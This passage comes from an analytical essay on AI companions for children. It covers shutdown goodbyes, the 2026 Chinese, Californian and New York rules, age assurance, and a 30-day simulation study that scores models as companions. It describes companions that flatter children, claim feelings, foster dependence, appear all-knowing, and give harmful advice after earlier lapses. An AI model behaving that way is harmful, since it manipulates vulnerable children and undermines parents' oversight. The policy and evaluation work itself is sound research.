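| 15 | "I'll stop working on June 1. Who would you talk to on a bad night after that? We could message them together." |

At the last session, a parent sits with a younger child, and the child receives something to keep, such as a printed book of their stories or, as with the borrowed storytelling robot, a photo. The companion says goodbye once, without saying that it will miss the child or will be watching from the shelf. Afterwards, the company deletes its records without selling them and confirms the deletion to the family.

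Most of this plan comes from the way therapists plan their last sessions with a child. Nobody has tested it with an AI companion that a child has known for years. A maker could start with the many children who already stop using its product each month. It could offer a planned goodbye to half of their families, chosen at random, and ask all the parents a month later how their child was doing.

A teenager who confides only in the companion needs another person to talk to, as well as a closing date and a keepsake. The companion should start looking for that person as soon as it knows it will close, and its maker should make sure that someone, such as a parent or school counselor, has agreed to take over before the last day.

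## Fixed age rules, or a companion that adapts to the individual child

Two twelve-year-old girls may be years apart in how well they see through flattery or calm themselves down. A law has to treat them alike, because a company can check a date of birth much more easily than it can measure maturity. China, California and New York all adopted rules on children's AI companions in 2026, with different age cutoffs. A companion could instead adapt to each child, which might suit both girls better. But the company would have to monitor them more closely, and it would sometimes misjudge them.

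### China bans virtual relatives

China's measures took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover AI services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Study aids are exempt only if they involve no such interaction, so the rules might cover a homework program that a child has come to confide in.

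The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the full text of measures that ban anyone from offering a person under 18 a virtual relative, partner or similar intimate relationship. A child under 14 needs a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other kind of companion. Everyone under 18 gets a "minor mode", with settings such as time limits and regular reminders of the real world. Parents can receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. These tools must suit different age bands, which the measures don't define.

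Other rules protect users of any age. When someone asks to stop, by voice, keyword or button, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. A toy that answered "stop" by suggesting one more game would break this rule. After every two hours of continuous use, the companion must remind the user how long they have been talking. If a user seems to be growing dependent, it must also remind them conspicuously that they are talking to AI, for instance with a pop-up message, though that would be little use to a four-year-old who can't read.

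It is unclear whether the ban on intimate relationships covers an AI that acts as a child's best friend. A virtual big sister seems illegal, yet the measures also encourage companies to develop AI for looking after children. A company might reasonably decide that a patient storyteller is allowed but a character who calls the child "little brother" is not.

Companies can also avoid such questions by closing a service. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that on the day the measures took effect, China's two largest AI platforms shut down their custom characters, with which millions of people had built relationships. Users had ten days' notice. The measures require a company to warn users before ending a service but set no minimum notice period, so a child gets a gradual farewell only if the company chooses to provide one.

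### California leaves the settings to parents

California already required chatbot companies to tell minors they were talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). SB 1119, which became law in September 2026, replaces those rules with much more detailed ones. Its main requirements start on July 1, 2027.

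The law (text in CalMatters, 2026) lets people under 18 use companion chatbots but restricts the default settings. The chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into new ones or send notifications, and a child can talk to it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a thirteen-year-old whose parents are too busy to set anything up gets the strictest version.

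In California, a child under 16 can have a long-lived AI companion only if a parent turns memory on, because a chatbot can't be one without memory. The law makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, which should let a companion remember a peanut allergy. Once the child turns 16, a company may turn memory on by default if it has effective ways to keep its safety measures from weakening, such as not letting the chatbot bring up risky subjects from earlier conversations. It may also let a sixteen-year-old reopen an old conversation, as long as it doesn't use the conversation to build a lasting profile.

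Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, praising a child excessively, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also must not claim a special understanding of the child.

If a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the company must alert a linked parent, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line, or do both. It can alert a parent only if that wouldn't put the child in serious danger, and it must tell the child that it is doing so. Because the company may choose the crisis line alone, parents can't count on being warned before anything happens.

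Independent auditors have to check each company's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can also sue.

### New York bans the features of friendship

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse calls this a short time to prepare.

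The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Some concern obvious dangers, such as sexually explicit material, encouragement of self-harm and advice to keep secrets from adults. Most of the others make a chatbot seem like a friend. The chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, present opinions as its own or ask unprompted about the child's feelings. It also may not use health information or personal matters that the child mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. Parents can't waive any of these rules, which are the same for a 5-year-old and a 17-year-old.

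Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called New York's chatbot bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). According to his organization's fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the bill targets chatbots that simulate companionship through personification, emotional engagement and the use of personal data. This writes into law the view that a chatbot should be a tool for children but never a friend. It has an advantage over banning chatbots outright because a child can still ask one to explain fractions.

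The law would also stop a companion from doing some things that seem good for children. A companion can notice that a sixteen-year-old has stopped mentioning friends only if it remembers what he said last month. A child who mentions a peanut allergy on Monday could get a recipe with peanuts on Wednesday, and the law has no safety exception like California's. The law's wording covers information "acquired from the user", so a parent could probably enter the allergy instead.

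The law also creates a problem for pretend play. It bars a chatbot from suggesting that it is a "real or fictional" character that is alive or has human emotions. A toy that plays the patient in a child's pretend hospital seems to break that rule, even though the child made up the patient.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The state attorney general can write regulations, which could answer some of these questions.

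Business groups had opposed the bill. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from essential technology, including educational and research tools. The final law does cover any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language. It exempts research and technical assistants only if they can't talk about anything else, so general chatbots aren't exempt. Even so, a company can comply by making its chatbot plainer with minors. The council's prediction will come true mainly if companies decide that excluding teenagers is cheaper. Character.AI had already excluded them from open-ended chat before these laws.

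### Five years without new chatbot toys

On November 24, weeks after PIRG published its latest toy tests, Hochul signed a ban on chatbot toys for children 12 and under. Hughes (2026) points out in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that the ban takes effect 90 days later, too late for the holiday season.

New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) bans making, distributing or selling chatbot toys in the state, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The state doesn't have to prove that a toy injured anyone. The ban expires in early 2032, five years after it starts. Families can keep toys they already have, and the ban doesn't apply to the same character in a tablet app.

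The age of 12 comes from a federal definition of a children's toy. It refers to the age of the children a toy is intended for, so the ban still covers a toy after its owner turns 13. This could make the ban easy to evade, because many Amazon listings for such toys already give an age range of 16 to 18. Enforcement will depend on whether the state judges a toy by the age on its label or by the toddler pictured in the listing.

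The ban's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, presented it as a chance to act in time. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), he compared the toys to Talky Tina, a murderous doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*. Precaution supports such a pause for preschoolers, but the act doesn't order any research, so legislators could know as little in 2032 as they do now.

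The case is weaker for eleven-year-olds, and for some autistic children, who may be calmer with a robot at home. The act has no exception for them, though a robot in a clinic might not count as a toy. Other places may copy the ban. By June 2026 the California Senate had passed a similar bill and a member of Congress had introduced one, while a bill in Maryland had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

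### Which birthdays matter

The table lists the ages at which each rule changes, along with Character.AI's own policy.

| Rule | Starts | Age | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | July 15, 2026 | 14 | The child no longer needs a guardian's consent |
| | | 18 | Minor mode and the ban on virtual relatives and partners end |
| California's SB 1119 | July 1, 2027 | 16 | Memory may be on by default, with safeguards, and companies no longer have to let parents block access |
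| | | 18 | The special protections end |
| New York's chatbot law | January 1, 2027 | 18 | All twelve bans end |
| New York's toy ban | Late February 2027 | None | The ban covers toys for children of 12 and under, whoever uses them |
| Character.AI's policy | November 2025 | 18 | Open-ended chat becomes available |

Between the ages of 13 and 17, China's and California's rules each change once, and New York's don't change. None of the rules changes at any age before 13, although a toddler and an eleven-year-old have much less in common than a sixteen-year-old and an adult. California requires notices in language that suits a child, and China requires parental tools that suit different ages, but both leave the details to companies.

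The sudden change at 18 is also odd. In New York, a companion that is not allowed to remember a girl's breakup from one day to the next would be allowed to flatter her and say it loves her once she turns 18. A long-lived companion that had been honest with her for years would have no good reason to do either.

Parents can remember a single age limit, and a company can't avoid it by deciding that a profitable user is unusually mature. Common Sense Media's under-18 rule has both advantages.

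### Finding out how old a user is

A fixed age rule is useful only if the company knows which users are under that age, so it depends on age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. In New York, a company may accept a user's stated age without checking only if the user says they are a minor. Otherwise it must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and then delete the information. California's law relies mainly on an age range from the phone's operating system or app store, but a company can also skip the check and give everyone the protections meant for children. China requires companies to identify minors and to offer a way to complain about a mistake.

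Suppose an age check wrongly treats 5% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors. On an app with 100,000 users under 18 and 900,000 adults, 5,000 minors would get the adult version and 45,000 adults would get the minors' version. Nearly a third of the people using the minors' version would be adults. The company could tighten the check to catch more minors, but even more adults would then have to prove their age.

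An age estimate based on a child's face or writing style can tell a six-year-old from an adult even if it is often off by two years. With that much error, though, it can't show whether a child has turned 14, as China's rule requires, or 16, as California's does.

A long-lived companion mostly avoids this problem, because the parent who sets it up for a small child can enter the child's date of birth. The company still has to make sure that the person setting it up is an adult, and that an older brother's settings don't apply when his little sister picks up the device.

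### Adjusting to the particular child

Even an accurate age is a poor guide to how well a child copes with a companion. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize China's measures for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering a person's mental condition. Under their approach, an anxious sixteen-year-old might get more protection than a confident one.

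To provide that protection, the company would have to find out which sixteen-year-olds are anxious. It could ask parents, who may not know, or analyze what every teenager says, which would mean keeping sensitive information about all of them to help some. China's measures already require a limited form of this monitoring, since a company has to look for signs of dependence or extreme distress in order to respond to them. New York shares China's fear of emotional dependence, but its law tries to make a companion unable to encourage it, and prevents the companion from using most of the information it would need to detect a gradual change.

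A companion would also tend to mistake fluent speech for maturity, because it can judge a child's vocabulary much more easily than their self-control. A well-read ten-year-old may sound fourteen and still get very upset when a game ends. A child who is learning a second language, or a deaf child who had no early access to sign language, may seem younger than they are. If the companion gave children more freedom for speaking fluently, it would give the ten-year-old too much and the other two too little.

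A thirteen-year-old who argues well for more privacy may still lack good judgment. Children would also learn what the companion was looking for, and some would act older to get around a limit.

### Thirty days with simulated children

Shen and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far to test companions by both age and vulnerability. Their 30-day simulation, TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), covers six areas of risk. Each area takes a different form at each of four stages, for a total of 24 risks. The table describes what a safe companion should do about each one.

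| Area | Ages 3–6 | Ages 7–13 | Ages 14–18 | Ages 19–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Make clear it isn't alive | Make clear it isn't a person | Avoid seeming too real | Be honest about what it is |
| Trust | Avoid seeming to know everything | Help without taking over | Offer several viewpoints | Leave decisions to the user |
| Dependence | Handle separation well | Lead back to real life | Set limits on intimacy | Encourage independence |
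| Social life | Support the parents | Set an example of kindness | Widen the teenager's sense of identity | Help the user connect with people |
| Values | Reinforce ordinary rules | Explain effects on others | Discuss values with nuance | Avoid stereotypes |
| Safety | Prevent physical danger | Discourage harm to others | Respond to a crisis | Protect sensitive data |

For each risk, the researchers wrote three characters with high, moderate and low vulnerability. Six AI models each played the companion to all 72 characters, for a total of 432 trials.

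Suppose that the character is a very vulnerable four-year-old and the risk is that she will think the companion is alive. She starts with high scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for traits such as separation anxiety. Each simulated day then goes as follows:

1. One AI model writes three possible scenes, which may be ordinary or may test the risk.
2. The software picks a scene. Each scene gets a speed, and the three race with some random variation until one crosses a finish line. Half the time, the speed is 0.5 + 1.5 × (*e* − *r*), where *e* is how strongly the scene appeals to the child's feelings and *r* is how strongly she holds back. If *e* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.2, the speed is 1.4. The rest of the time, chance sets the speed.
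3. Another model turns the child's scores into private thoughts, and a third uses them to speak as the child. She and the companion exchange up to seven messages, with reminders of three relevant events from earlier days.
4. The software adjusts each of the child's scores by at most 0.2, so that she doesn't change implausibly fast.

A separate model, GPT-4.1, grades the companion's replies each day from 0 to 4. If a day scores 0 or 1, GPT-4.1 checks for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off the scores for those days. For example, a companion might go along with a hostile remark on day 2, which seems minor until the companion gives openly harmful advice on day 5.

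Three experts also graded 100 of the conversations without seeing GPT-4.1's grades. Agreement was good, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Scores at each stage

The table lists each stage's average score, the product the companion was supposed to be, and the model that played the user. The last column is the share of trials whose running average was at or above the first day's score, averaged over the 30 days.

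| Stage | Product | Model playing the user | Average score (0–4) | Share at or above first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | "Bobo", a child's companion | GPT-4o | 2.91 | 55.3% |
| 7–13 | "Tutor Book", a study helper | Qwen-Max | 3.17 | 54.5% |
| 14–18 | "Sister Lucy", an emotional-support companion | Llama-4-Maverick | 3.17 | 51.3% |
| 19–29 | "Mingfei", a very humanlike companion | GPT-4o | 2.64 | 56.1% |

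The models did worst with young adults and second worst with the youngest children. But adolescents have the lowest share in the last column, so Shen and colleagues think short tests are most misleading for this group. They suggest that a single conversation with a teenager may contain good advice, but that over weeks the teenager confides more, tests limits more subtly and relies on the companion in emotional moments. They recommend testing for at least 20 simulated days, or about 140 exchanges.

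This explanation is plausible, but the measure of decline could produce the same pattern. A trial that starts with a score of 4 falls below its first day as soon as any later day scores 3, and no later score can make up for the drop because 4 is the maximum. A trial that starts at 0 can never fall below its first day. Trials that start well are therefore more likely to count as declines. The two stages with the highest average scores do have the lowest shares in the last column, and young adults, with the lowest average, have the highest. The researchers could check this by comparing only trials that started with the same score.

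The average scores are also hard to compare across ages because each stage had different risks, a different product and, in most cases, a different model playing the user. A teenager talking to an emotional-support companion will raise more intimate subjects than a ten-year-old talking to a study helper. "Sister Lucy" might now be illegal for minors in China if a regulator decided that she was a virtual relative.

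A designer can learn more from the lowest scores. Three of the six lowest concerned children. With ages 3 to 6, companions too often seemed to know everything (2.24) or failed to make clear that they weren't alive (2.41). With ages 7 to 13, they were poor at helping without doing the work for the child (2.47). The other three concerned young adults, including the lowest score, 1.92 for encouraging independence. The models did better at refusing to help with harm and at supporting parents. Companies are more likely to have trained their models to refuse dangerous requests than to let a child struggle with a math problem.

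The score for seeming alive may be a little unfair, because the grading guide, like New York's law, makes too little allowance for pretend play. If a child offers the companion a pretend hamburger and it says the hamburger was delicious, the companion scores a 1 for misleading the child. But a child who is pretending hasn't been misled, and correcting her would repeat Gabbo's mistake with the imaginary present.

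The results by vulnerability matter most for a companion that adapts to the child. When a teenager tested the limits of intimacy, all six models did worse with the moderately vulnerable character than with either of the others. Shen and colleagues think obvious distress triggers a model's safeguards, while hints and gradual testing don't. If so, a companion that became careful only when a child seemed upset would miss many who needed care. However, the study had only one moderately vulnerable character for this risk, so the models may have done worse because that character's story was harder to handle.

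The most important limitation is that language models played the children. They can imitate how a four-year-old talks, but nobody knows whether they change over a month as a real child would. The simulated child never gets bored and goes outside, and has no real mother to notice that something is wrong. The simulation is useful because it can reveal bad replies before a real child hears them, but it can't show how many children would come to harm or at what age a companion becomes safe.

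### Fixed limits and flexible help

The evidence supports using a child's age to set what a companion may do, and the child's own performance to set how much help it gives. Rules on romance, claims to have feelings, session length and privacy should depend on age, because misjudging a child's maturity could do real harm and a company has an interest in being lenient. The companion can adapt its vocabulary, hints and game difficulty to the child, because a wrong guess causes only brief boredom or confusion.

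Flexible help doesn't require much surveillance. The tutoring rule that Wood and Wood tested needs only the result of the child's last attempt. If there are five levels of hint, a companion can start each session at level 3, which is at most two levels from the right one. It can then delete the level when the session ends. This approach would work in New York as well as in California.

A companion can reasonably become more careful without permission, but only a parent should be able to relax a limit early, and only where the law allows it. If a thirteen-year-old gets upset whenever a session ends, the companion can shorten the sessions and suggest that a parent help with the change. If a ten-year-old talks like a fourteen-year-old, it can discuss harder books with her and still end the conversation at the time set for a ten-year-old.

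For a child under six, a parent can judge most of what the child is ready for better than any software. School-age children can help by saying whether an explanation was too easy or too hard. From about 11, the companion should tell children which limits will change and when, so that they don't have to act older to find out.

California's rule could give researchers the kind of comparison they missed with Character.AI. From July 2027, teenagers just over 16 may have companions with memory on by default, while those just under 16 will need a parent to turn it on. Researchers could ask both groups how often they see their friends, starting before the younger group turns 16, to learn whether a companion's memory affects teenagers' social lives.
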